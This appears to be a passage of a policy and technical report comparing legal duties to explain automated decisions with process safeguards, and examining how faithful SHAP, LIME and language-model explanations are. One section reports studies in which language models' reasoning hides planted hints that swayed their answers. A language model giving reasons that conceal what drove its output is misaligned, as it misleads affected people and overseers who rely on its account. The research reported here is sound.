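Reviewers can make a similar mistake about a single case. Chung and colleagues trained a model to classify lung tumours as benign or malignant, with 86% accuracy, and produced maps of the parts of each scan that it focused on. The maps highlighted the tumours, which might reassure a doctor, but they do not show whether the model classified the tumours correctly. A reviewer may even give the explanation more weight than the output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge who rejects a plea agreement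 because the explanation lists the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record, even though the system predicted a low risk of reoffending.

A regulator who samples a bank's refusal letters may find only lawful reasons even if the bank's model uses gender. Martens and colleagues point out that a bank could automatically discard any explanation that mentions gender and send a different one that is also technically correct. According to Chung and colleagues, lawmakers treat explainability as a matter of implementation when it is still a fundamental research problem. Lawmakers may then write duties that companies cannot properly meet, and mistake the companies' paperwork for success.

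The affected person usually has one letter and nothing to compare it with. In another of Martens and colleagues' examples, a credit explanation cites "employment stability", which the model does not use. An applicant who believes it might stay in a job she dislikes for another year and then be refused again. Chung and colleagues observe that an opaque system at least makes people wary, whereas an explanation required by law comes with "a false aura of trustworthiness". CK had reason to be suspicious because her good score did not fit the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a plausible bad score, she might have given up.

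### How well the premises hold

The claim that the law does not require explanations to be true is only partly right. The Court of Justice requires companies to describe the procedure they actually applied, and American creditors must state their principal reasons, so an invented explanation breaks the law in both the EU and the United States. But neither rule sets a minimum level of fidelity, and an explanation that nobody disputes may never be checked.

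The other premises are empirical. There is little evidence that organisations choose the cheapest explanation that will be accepted. Chung and colleagues discuss two vendors by name, and their survey covers what companies sell, not what deployers buy or why. Organisations do have an incentive to keep explanations cheap, though. Martens and colleagues describe a card company that explains 100 million transactions a day, which at one cent each would cost $1 million a day.

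Chung and colleagues cite studies in which explanations increased users' trust, and one in which they made fraud analysts less accurate. But explanations can also reduce trust. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who receives 20 unfamiliar numbers with each prediction, decides that the model can't be working well, and ignores advice that would have improved the bank's lending.

Having no explanation can make people more careful. Edwards and Veale describe a Scottish case from 1993, *Northern Metco Estates*, about compensation for land. The tribunal had little evidence of how a computer system had calculated one figure, and seemed more inclined to disregard the figure than to find out. A plausible explanation might have led it to accept the figure, whether or not the calculation was right.

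The argument's weakest premise is that explanation requirements weaken other checks. Edwards and Veale present this as a danger, and Busuioc and colleagues infer it from concepts and legal texts. Neither group measured whether organisations test their systems less once they have to explain them. The EU's AI Act combines the right to an explanation with duties to test, log and oversee high-risk systems, so EU lawmakers did not treat explanations as a substitute for other checks.

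Because of the postponement, the EU will have the explanation duty, at least on paper, until December 2027 without the checks that were meant to accompany it in uses such as hiring and credit. Lawmakers had practical reasons for the delay, so it is not evidence that explanations made them complacent. Britain's reform fits the argument more closely because, for many decisions, it replaced a stricter rule with a set of safeguards, though information about the decision was only one of them.

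### Whether a quality test would answer the argument

Most of these critics would keep explanation duties in some form. Edwards and Veale give individual rights "a firm place in the toolbox", and Martens and colleagues say explanations can be vital. Chung and colleagues want lawmakers to set clear standards, and consider the American credit rule effective within its narrow field. The critics object to duties that an organisation can satisfy with any plausible text.

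Wasserman Rozen and colleagues go further, arguing that an explanation tool cannot make a model more careful or show respect for a person. If they are right, more faithful explanations would not help. They do not want to abandon the tools, but they urge regulators to examine the system itself, including its data and life cycle.

A law can set a standard for explanations by listing what they must contain. Under France's Digital Republic Act and a 2017 decree, a person subject to an administrative decision can ask how far an algorithm contributed to it, what data it used and where the data came from. The person can also ask for the parameters applied to their case and, where appropriate, their weights. Edwards and Veale consider this an improvement on the GDPR, partly because it also covers decision support. A detailed list makes it harder to give a vague answer, but the details can still be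 false.

Requiring a minimum level of fidelity would rule out false details, such as the letter that cites employment stability when the model does not use it, and the straight line that misleads the applicant with the high LSAT score. It would not help the loan officer in the phone bill example, because the system did count an unpaid debt, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would look plausible to her.

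To protect reviewers from false assurance, a regulator would need to test whether explanations help them catch errors. It could give loan officers a batch of decisions that includes known errors, both with and without explanations, and compare how many errors they catch. A tool that makes 90% of wrong decisions look plausible would probably fail, even if its explanations closely matched the model.

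The false-assurance argument can also apply to safeguards other than explanations. Edwards and Veale give the example of TrustE, whose privacy seal was meant to show that a company handled data properly. TrustE had a long history of overlooking its members' major data breaches or punishing them lightly, and Edwards and Veale note that such schemes depend on their members' fees. Anyone who would rely on documented procedures instead of explanations has to show that the documents would not be just as falsely reassuring.

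## The case for process requirements and four-eyes review

Supporters of process requirements point out that the person affected cannot see many of a system's errors. If a bank's software attaches debts to the wrong people's files, explanations help only the applicants who read them and complain, while one good test could reveal the fault and let the bank fix it for everyone. Some supporters would accept an opaque system that had passed strict tests, while others would still require explanations as one duty among several.

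### Eight steps and the records they leave

An organisation that followed the whole proposal would take eight steps, and each would leave a record that somebody else could check.

| Step | Record it leaves | Who could inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use | Statement of the system's purpose, the people it affects and the uses it is not meant for | The public |
| Test on relevant cases | Test report with error rates, overall and by group | Independent testers and the regulator; the public in summary |
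| Document data and limits | List of data sources, known gaps and conditions in which the system does badly | Reviewers, auditors, the regulator |
| Log each output | Inputs, model version, output and date | Appeal reviewer, regulator, court; the person on request |
| Assign reviewers with time and authority | Training, caseloads and the number of outputs each reviewer overrode | Auditors, the regulator |
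| Require two approvals for grave decisions | Two separate judgments, each with reasons | Appeal reviewer, auditors, court |
| Monitor errors | Regular report comparing outputs with what happened later | The regulator; the public in summary |
| Allow appeal | The complaint, any new evidence, the result and any correction | The person, regulator, court |

Canadian government rules and American bank guidance already include most of these steps. Requiring two approvals is more familiar from other fields, such as competition law.

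Whether a step is useful depends on its details. Test cases must resemble the people the system will assess, because a credit model that is 90% accurate overall may do much worse on students if the bank built it from the records of middle-aged homeowners. A log has to preserve the data as they stood on the day of the decision. If the credit agency corrects a file in June, the file no longer shows why the bank refused a loan in March. A reviewer who must clear 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, whatever her formal authority, and an auditor needs to see caseloads as well as signatures to notice this.

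### Testing in place of explaining

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, want regulators to put much more weight on validation, which means testing whether a system's outputs are accurate and reliable for their intended use. They share the critics' view that explanations can mislead people, and add that making a model explainable can reduce its accuracy, delay its release or cost a great deal. Testers can compare outputs with the facts even if nobody understands how the system calculated them, and a regulator can set a benchmark that the system must meet.

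Legal requirements should depend on whether a system is valid and whether anyone can explain it. A simple model for managing stock may be both valid and explainable. For a deep learning system that is reliable but opaque, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would rely on testing before and after release, and on liability when the system fails. They would let developers try out an explainable but unproven system in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with lighter rules. They would consider banning some systems that are both opaque and unreliable. Independent bodies would test high-risk systems, and public money would pay for datasets and computing so that smaller firms could afford the tests.

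Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel say that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and that developers should still have to invest in explainability where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. A lender could dispute what counts as "reasonable" for years. They also say validation is often cheaper than explanation, but give no figures.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and researchers still do not fully understand how lithium steadies people with bipolar disorder. Patients take both drugs because trials and long experience show that they work. It is hard to see why a credit model should have to meet a higher standard than a medicine.

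The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because a drug trial includes people who did not get the drug, while a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. To use invented figures, suppose a bank accepts 8,000 of 10,000 applicants and 320 of those borrowers default. The bank can count those 320 mistakes, but if 600 of the 2,000 people it refused would have repaid, its records won't show this, and the model may pass every test while wrongly refusing them. The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of the people its model rejects, but it would lose money on some of them.

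Patients can also notice and report harm in a way that loan applicants can't. A patient who gets a rash from a new pill can tell her doctor, who can stop the treatment. But to an applicant, a wrongful refusal looks the same as a correct one.

### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Putting a person in charge of the final decision is the most popular process requirement, but Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that it mostly fails. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American tools that score criminal defendants or reports of child neglect. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

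Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most of the research he reviews suggests that people oversee algorithms badly, following wrong outputs and overriding right ones. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. This leads to the second flaw, which is that ineffective oversight makes a faulty system look safe to adopt if everyone believes the oversight works. The false-assurance argument about explanations therefore applies to human review too.

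Green's best example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings about the tool and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, in which case it has to be good enough to do so. Relying on the judge's discretion doesn't establish that the score is useful or that it is good enough.

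Oversight can also shift blame onto the people doing it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the suppliers and the police chief blamed the officers' poor investigation, although the officers had not chosen the system and the chief himself said it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would therefore make an agency justify a system before using it. The agency would have to show in a report that the system suits the decision, that it passed rigorous tests, and that the planned form of human oversight works. It would test the oversight in experiments, first with lay people and then with the officials who will use the system. It would also need a plan for tracking overrides after launch. The agency could not use the system until the public or an elected body had approved the report. Green's model for this is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts,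 which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he proposes the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft and must respond to comments.

He would base the amount of human involvement on how far the decision calls for individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He would let a trustworthy algorithm decide most cases where discretion matters little, because too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. People should decide alone where discretion matters a lot and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

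Green writes about governments, but the same reasoning would weaken the case for having two bank employees approve every refusal. If the bank's model is good and small loans need little discretion, the reviewers might do harm. If the model is bad, the bank should fix or drop it. Either way, the bank would have to show that two reviewers catch errors before counting them as a safeguard.

The report this proposal requires could give the same false comfort as the human reviewer it replaced. The agency writes the report, and a city council with a long agenda may approve it without reading it closely or asking many questions. Green admits that involving the public properly remains an open challenge.

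### A second pair of eyes for cartel investigators

De Cooman (2024), in *Whose Bias Is It, Anyway?*, applies four-eyes review to competition authorities, which can use software to search for cartels by looking for suspicious patterns in prices or bids. A red flag shows only that a market does not behave as a competitive one should, so officials must investigate before they can prove anything, for example through a dawn raid, an unannounced inspection of a company's premises.

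The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. De Cooman traces part of it to paperwork, since an official who rejects the software's recommendation has to write a careful justification, while one who follows it can rely on the recommendation. The software is also right more often than not, so disagreeing feels risky. Once officials accept a red flag, they tend to see later evidence as confirming it.

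The AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. De Cooman thinks awareness is too weak a safeguard and wants the authority to prove that its officials did not rely too heavily on the output. A separate team would check how the investigators used the software. He adopts a definition of four-eyes review in which one person must approve both another's decision and the written reasons for it.

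French and Belgian competition law already divides the work in a similar way. In France, an investigation service gathers the evidence and writes a report, and an independent board hears the companies and decides. Belgium's authority has a similar split, and its deciding body has described its task as checking the accuracy, consistency, completeness and reliability of the investigators' data. The split is meant to counter tunnel vision, since people who have spent years building a case find it hard to drop. De Cooman reasons that the same structure should also help against automation bias.

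That inference needs evidence, because the biases have different sources. A board member has no stake in the investigators' past work, but she may be just as swayed by the software's red flag as they were. The board also can't prevent the raid if it first sees the case after the investigators have finished.

The European Commission both investigates and decides cases, and De Cooman doubts that it will agree to be split. He would instead give the review to its Hearing Officer, an independent official who protects companies' procedural rights. The Commission created the post in 1982, after complaints that it acted as judge, jury and prosecutor. Since 2011 the role has covered the investigation phase, which means the review could come before a raid. But the Commission would still take the final decision, so it is unclear whether the Hearing Officer could block a raid, as four-eyes review requires,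 or only advise against it.

In De Cooman's proposal, the second reviewer supplements the stated reasons. EU law requires the Commission to have reasonable grounds for suspicion before a dawn raid, and to state its reasons well enough for a court to review them. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a request for information to HeidelbergCement because the stated reasons were "excessively succinct, vague and generic". De Cooman expects the same result if an official writes only that the software raised a flag. The second reviewer needs the reasons as much as the court does, because without them she can only approve the flag itself.

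Some American agencies instead require a second approval when staff override an algorithm. Green mentions that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to score reports of child neglect, requires written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Such a rule may prevent careless overrides, but it makes disagreeing with the algorithm more work than agreeing with it.

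### Canada's rising scale of duties

Canada's federal government adopted a process model in March 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties that become stricter as a decision's likely impact grows, from Level I for brief and reversible effects to Level IV for irreversible ones. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that give an officer a score, summary or recommendation, even when the officer makes the decision. It applies to about 97 federal institutions but not to private banks, the Canada Revenue Agency, national security systems, or systems from before April 2020 that have not changed significantly.

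A department finds its level by filling in a questionnaire, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The level depends on the risk score as a percentage of the maximum, with Level III starting at 51%. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it may deduct 15% from its risk score.

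That deduction can move a project down a level. A project with 92 risk points scores 54% and falls in Level III. With 62 points for safeguards, its risk score drops to about 78 points, or 46%, which puts it in Level II. Rewarding a department for good safeguards is reasonable, but the department fills in the answers itself and need only produce evidence on request. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should also choose the option with the lowest score, so an unknown risk is scored as the lowest risk.

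Under the April 2023 text of the directive, a Level III system needs approval from the deputy head, the senior official who runs the department, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Level II systems need neither. Green notes that a human must make the final decision where the impact is high or very high. Systems at Levels II to IV also need a peer review by outside experts, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The 2023 text requires departments to publish the review or a plain summary of it before launch.

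Other duties apply at every level. Departments must test for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes, document the system's decisions and tell people how to challenge them. They complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, then publish the final version on a government website, where journalists and researchers can read it without waiting for someone to complain. If a department buys proprietary software, the government must keep the right to examine and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to bring in outside auditors, so a supplier cannot use trade secrecy to keep them out.

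The Canadian model includes explanations. At Level I, a department publishes a general account of common results, while at Level IV it must give a person a meaningful explanation with every decision that denies a benefit or service. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing and monitoring and made senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive's requirements do not show how faithfully departments follow them.

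### How banks check their models

American banks have worked under a similar discipline since 2011, when regulators issued guidance on "model risk", the danger of losses from faulty models or from using good ones wrongly. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

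Under the guidance, a bank validates a model by examining whether its design and assumptions make sense, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it as customers and markets change. Validation normally begins before first use, although the bank may use the model sooner if the business need is urgent, with extra controls such as limits on use. The bank should keep an inventory of its models, document its work, and validate vendor models even if the vendor withholds the code. For a model whose theory is hard to assess, the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical.

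The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get it changed. This resembles four-eyes review, except that the second reviewer examines the model rather than each customer, so one expert who finds a fault may protect thousands of applicants. The regulators rely less on organisational structure than De Cooman does, saying that a validation's quality depends on its rigour and effectiveness.

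Unlike Canada's directive, the guidance is not binding. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which a bank might use to read applications or write refusal letters. In April the regulators were planning to ask for information about such models, according to KPMG (2026).

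The guidance's bigger limitation for someone refused a loan is that it is meant to control model risk, which it defines by adverse financial consequences. A bank suffers those mainly when it lends to people who don't repay. Turning away a creditworthy applicant costs it only the interest she would have paid. Fair-lending law gives banks other reasons to care about her, but a bank could manage its model risk well without noticing that it had wrongly refused her.

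### A refused loan, step by step

The woman whose file contains somebody else's €3,200 phone bill now applies to a bank that follows all eight steps. Before launch, the bank specifies that the model will be used for car loans of up to €25,000. Its testers check 500 files against the original creditors' records and find ten debts that belong to other people. The bank changes its software so that a debt must match an applicant's date of birth as well as their name. This fixes most of the errors without the affected people ever knowing about them. But the phone company did not record a date of birth, so the software matches the bill by name alone and it stays in the woman's file.

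Her application arrives in March. The system logs her data, the model version and a low score. The first loan officer has to write down her own view before she sees the score, which Green lists among the more promising ways to improve oversight. She sees an unpaid bill and recommends refusal. A second officer, who cannot see the first officer's view, does the same. Both officers are careful and have plenty of time.

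The bank tells the woman that it has refused her a loan and that she may appeal. She could ask for her log entry, but the letter gives her no reason to suspect a mistake in it. She appeals, writing that she has always paid her bills. The reviewer opens the log, sees an apparently unpaid bill, and concludes that she is forgetful or dishonest. In its year-end monitoring report, the bank compares the model's predictions with the repayments of people who got loans, which excludes her.

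In this case, every step worked roughly as intended, and the bank still wronged someone who doesn't know why. This is the main objection to relying on process alone.

Supporters of process requirements can answer that explanations also leave many people without help. Green points out that a right to human review puts the burden on individuals, after the harm is done, and that many lack the means or knowledge to use it. In an invented example, wrongly matched debts cause 200 refusals a year. If every refusal letter names the debt and one applicant in ten gets the mistake corrected, explanations help 20 people. If a better matching rule removes half of the errors, it helps 100, including people who would not have acted on a letter. The other 100 would still need the letter, so the example favours having both.

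A better answer is a process requirement that the bank show applicants each negative entry in their files and ask whether it is correct before refusing them. The woman would spot the mistake at once, while correcting it could still change the decision. The bank would not have to explain its model, and its log would record that it asked.

It works less well when the model draws the wrong inference from correct facts. If the model lowers her score because she moved house three times in two years, she will confirm the addresses and never learn that they counted against her. Testing might show that the model scores people who move often too low, provided the bank has lent to enough of them. If her circumstances are unusual, perhaps because she moved to care for a relative, only she can tell the bank, and to do that she has to know that it matters.

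### Process as part of the explanation

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, treats both outcome-based and process-based explanations as part of justifying a result to the person affected. Its *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes outcome-based explanations, which give the reasoning behind a particular decision, from process-based ones, which show that the organisation followed good practice when it designed and used the system.

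The guidance applies the distinction to six subjects: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the impact on people. On data, for example, the bank would give the woman a process-based explanation of where it got its training data and how it checked their quality, and an outcome-based explanation of which data it used in her case and where they came from. Much of the process-based explanation could come straight from the records in the eight steps, so a bank that had kept them could supply it with little extra work.

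The ICO lists reassurance among the purposes of explaining data, and says that explaining fairness is key to increasing people's confidence in a system. Organisations may choose what to include based on the context. If the bank sent the woman only the process-based part, it would tell her that it had tested its model, checked 500 files and had two officers approve her refusal. These statements would all be true, but they would give her less reason to ask about the phone bill.

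## Do explanations describe what the system did?

An outcome-based explanation would help the woman find the phone bill only if it named what the model had counted against her. A lender with a complex model would probably get its reasons from a feature attribution tool. One of the most popular is SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a sum that several players earned together.

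### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP compares the applicant with a baseline, which can be one reference person or the average of many. It starts from the baseline's data, switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much the output changes at each switch. The change can depend on which inputs have already switched, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for input *j* out of *d* inputs:

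φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group of inputs *S* that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the group. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* switch before *j*.

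Suppose a bank scores applicants with the model *f*(*a*, *b*) = *ab*, where *a* is the number of missed payments and *b* is the number of open loans, and refuses anyone who scores 4 or more. An applicant with two missed payments and three open loans scores 6. The bank could compare her with someone who has one open loan and either one missed payment or none.

| Baseline (*a*, *b*) | Order of switching | Change from *a* | Change from *b* |
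|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | *a* first | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | *b* first | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | **Average** | **2** | **3** |
| (0, 1) | *a* first | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | *b* first | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | **Average** | **4** | **2** |

Both averages are correct Shapley values. Her application and the model are the same in both cases, but the bank would tell her that the main reason was her loans if it used the first baseline and her missed payments if it used the second.

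### The choice of comparison group

The same thing happens with realistic credit models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) trained models on simulated credit records. To explain 2,000 refusals, they compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between these two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Because the data were simulated, they could also replace the trained model with the true risk formula, which changed the leading reason for only about 7%. The choice of comparison group therefore affected the leading reason much more often than the model's errors did.

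In one example, picked as an extreme case, an applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her credit limit. The randomly chosen group also used 53% of their limits on average, so in that comparison her credit use contributed almost nothing and the late payment was the leading reason. When she was compared with the similar group, who had all paid late at some point but used only 27% of their limits, credit use became the leading reason.

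American law lets the lender choose the comparison group. The official interpretation of Regulation B requires no single method, and its examples include comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark and comparing her with all applicants. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a comparison close to the pass mark, because the letter should tell the applicant where she fell short. That seems right, but "close to the pass mark" isn't precise enough. Sudjianto and Burakov's two groups were both close to it, yet they produced different leading reasons for a third of applicants.

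### Different tools, different runs

People who build models often see explanation tools contradict each other. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they came across this in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online study for the same paper, people either settled the conflict with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite tool, or did not know how to settle it.

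*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP with LIME on credit-risk models. Eight inputs appeared in both tools' top ten, but in a different order. LIME's most important input, whether the borrower owned a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP. These rankings cover all borrowers together, so they do not show how often letters based on the two tools would differ for the same person.

SHAP can give different explanations for the same decision each time it is run. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible groups of inputs, so the software usually samples from them, and it also samples the people used for the baseline. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP twice on one refused applicant in a German credit dataset, without changing the model or her data. The top three factors were the loan amount, her existing credit lines and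 the length of the loan in the first run, and her savings, current account and credit history in the second. The model was highly confident in the refusal, and Hwang and colleagues found that confident predictions did not always have stable explanations on their other datasets either.

A bank could hide this variation by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which samples the software draws. The applicant would then get the same three reasons every time, but their selection would be just as arbitrary. Larger samples reduce the variation but take more computing time. In one of Hwang and colleagues' set-ups, explaining 9,000 predictions with a baseline of only 100 people took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

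Explanations can also change a lot when the applicant's data barely change. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored several tools for robustness on data about bank customers and home-equity loans. SHAP and LIME averaged below 0.50, the paper's threshold for high instability, while DeepLIFT, a tool for neural networks, did much better. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that no tool can fully eliminate this instability, because it comes from approximating a complex model with a simple one. Some of the instability may accurately reflect the model, though. If a model treats incomes just above and just below €30,000 very differently, faithful explanations should also differ.

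Some evidence is more favorable to SHAP. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then replaced their exact ages with the midpoint of an age band. Depending on the bands, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in the SHAP value for age even though the model's prediction stayed the same. But the ranking of the inputs hardly changed, and the top three were typically identical, so a letter that listed three reasons without numbers would usually have stayed the same.

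Retraining the model can also change the explanation. Two inputs often carry much the same information, as income and the ratio of debt to income do, and equally accurate models can then rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stay the same when the bank retrains, and put every pair in order. If one model relies more on income and its successor relies more on the debt ratio, a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models, unless it treats the two inputs as tied. The paper reports this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

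They recommend averaging the attributions of 25 or more models, which gives stable rankings with ties. The average is useful to a researcher who wants to know what predicts default, but it is less suited to a refusal letter, because one model refused the applicant and most of the models in the average had nothing to do with her. The letter can still be accurate if retraining would have changed the main reason, but she could then fairly complain that the model relied on her income by chance.

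### What attributions cannot reveal

Even a perfectly computed attribution may not answer the applicant's question. She wants to know what would happen if something in her file were different, but a Shapley value compares her with a baseline. With a single input, the value is *f*(*x*) − *f*(baseline). If she earns €30,000 and the baseline earns €50,000, the value is the difference between the scores at those two incomes. She cannot learn from it whether earning €31,000 would raise or lower her score.

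Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalized this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the baseline's. In the example above, 2 + 3 is the gap between scores of 6 and 1, and 4 + 2 is the gap between 6 and 0. A method is linear if, when the model just adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties.

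Suppose someone uses these attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Call the worst-case chance of recognising one behaviour the sensitivity, and the worst-case chance of recognising the other the specificity. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

No way of reading the attributions can guarantee a better result than a coin flip. This is because a flexible model can behave one way near the applicant and almost any way near the baseline, and the attribution mixes its behavior in both places.

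A worst-case theorem might not matter for the models people build in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test, both at predicting which way to change an input and at identifying inputs that made little difference. LIME and other tools that use only the model's behaviour near the person's data sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but nobody could have known in advance when.

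Their alternative is to test the model directly by changing the input and running it again. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to have a more than 90% chance of detecting whether small changes to ten inputs can move the output. By comparison, Patel's SHAP set-up ran the model on 60,000 made-up records to explain each person's result, which took about two and a half seconds.

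Günther and colleagues extended the pessimistic results to other kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other people that the decision alone allows. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size, and counterfactual explanations are uninformative for smooth models with no limit on how sharply the output can change. For example, a bank may truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she earned €200 more a month, even though its model would refuse her at €300 more.

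Both kinds of explanation become informative once the model is simple enough, for example if its trees have limited depth or its output can only change gradually. Günther and colleagues suggest telling people about the model's stability along with the explanation. In the €200 case, the bank could guarantee that a higher income never lowers anyone's score, and the applicant could then rely on its explanation.

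All these results assume that the bank is honest. Patel cites earlier research showing that people who want to deceive can make SHAP and LIME produce harmless-looking reasons for decisions made by a biased rule.

### Language models that explain themselves

A bank could also have a language model read applications and write the refusal letters. The reasons would be easy to read, but the model produces them the same way as any other text, and they may not match what led to the decision.

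Researchers test whether a model's explanations describe what it did by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that favours a wrong answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 on its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on DeepSeek-R1. For some kinds of hint, the reasoning acknowledged the influence as little as 25% of the time.

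Those two models date from early 2025, and later tests cover more systems. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion paper to *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tried six kinds of hint on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. It found unfaithful reasoning in every model family, although the rates varied a lot. Models were less likely to acknowledge hints that worked through social pressure, such as a user's stated opinion, than hints that involved breaking a rule.

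*Lie to Me* put overall faithfulness at 69.7% when a Claude model acted as judge, and at 82.6% when scored by a combination of text matching and another language model. For hints based on the user's opinion, the two methods were 43 percentage points apart. Neither figure shows that models have improved since 2025, because both are overall rates and the 25% figure covered only the worst kinds of hint. A regulator who set a minimum rate would also have to specify the scoring method, because the result depends on it.

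Both 2026 papers distinguish the reasoning that a model writes before answering, which the user may never see, from the answer. *Lie to Me* found that the reasoning often showed awareness of a hint that the answer did not mention. An applicant would get only the answer. A bank that also logged the reasoning would have better, though still incomplete, evidence of what influenced the decision.

These tests work because the researchers know which hint they planted. In a real loan application, nobody knows beforehand which details affected the decision, so an examiner would have to change one detail at a time, such as the postcode, and check whether the letters mention the details that alter the decision.

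Researchers have also begun to check a model's account against its internal activity. They train a probe, a small program that uses the numbers inside the model to predict something about it, such as its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that a 2026 study used probes to show that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning as if they hadn't. This is progress because the evidence doesn't depend on the model's own words.

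A probe's result is still far from a reason that a bank could put in a letter. A probe can show that a model contains some information, but not that the model used it. To show that the model used it, a researcher would have to alter the model's internal activity and see whether the answer changes. The bank would also need access to the model's internals, which it won't have if it pays another company to run the model.

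### Models that are their own explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the more radical position that organisations should use interpretable models for important decisions, so that the explanation is the calculation itself. According to Leonelli's summary, Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations are unstable, often unfaithful to the model, and give no formal guarantee of accountability.

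Banks have long done this with scorecards, which give points for each fact about the applicant and add them up. Suppose the woman with the phone bill gets 620 points for everything else in her file and loses 45 for the unpaid debt, which leaves her with 575 when she needs 600. She can check the sum and see that she would have passed without the debt. Shapley values are also much less ambiguous here, because the order of switching makes no difference when a model only adds. Only the choice of baseline is still open to dispute.

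A model can be interpretable without being a sum. The bank that multiplies missed payments by loans could tell the applicant that her two missed payments times her three loans is six, and that it refuses anyone who scores 4 or more. She could then work out that the bank would have accepted her with one fewer missed payment, but not with one fewer loan. This explanation is simple and complete, whereas SHAP produced two conflicting ones.

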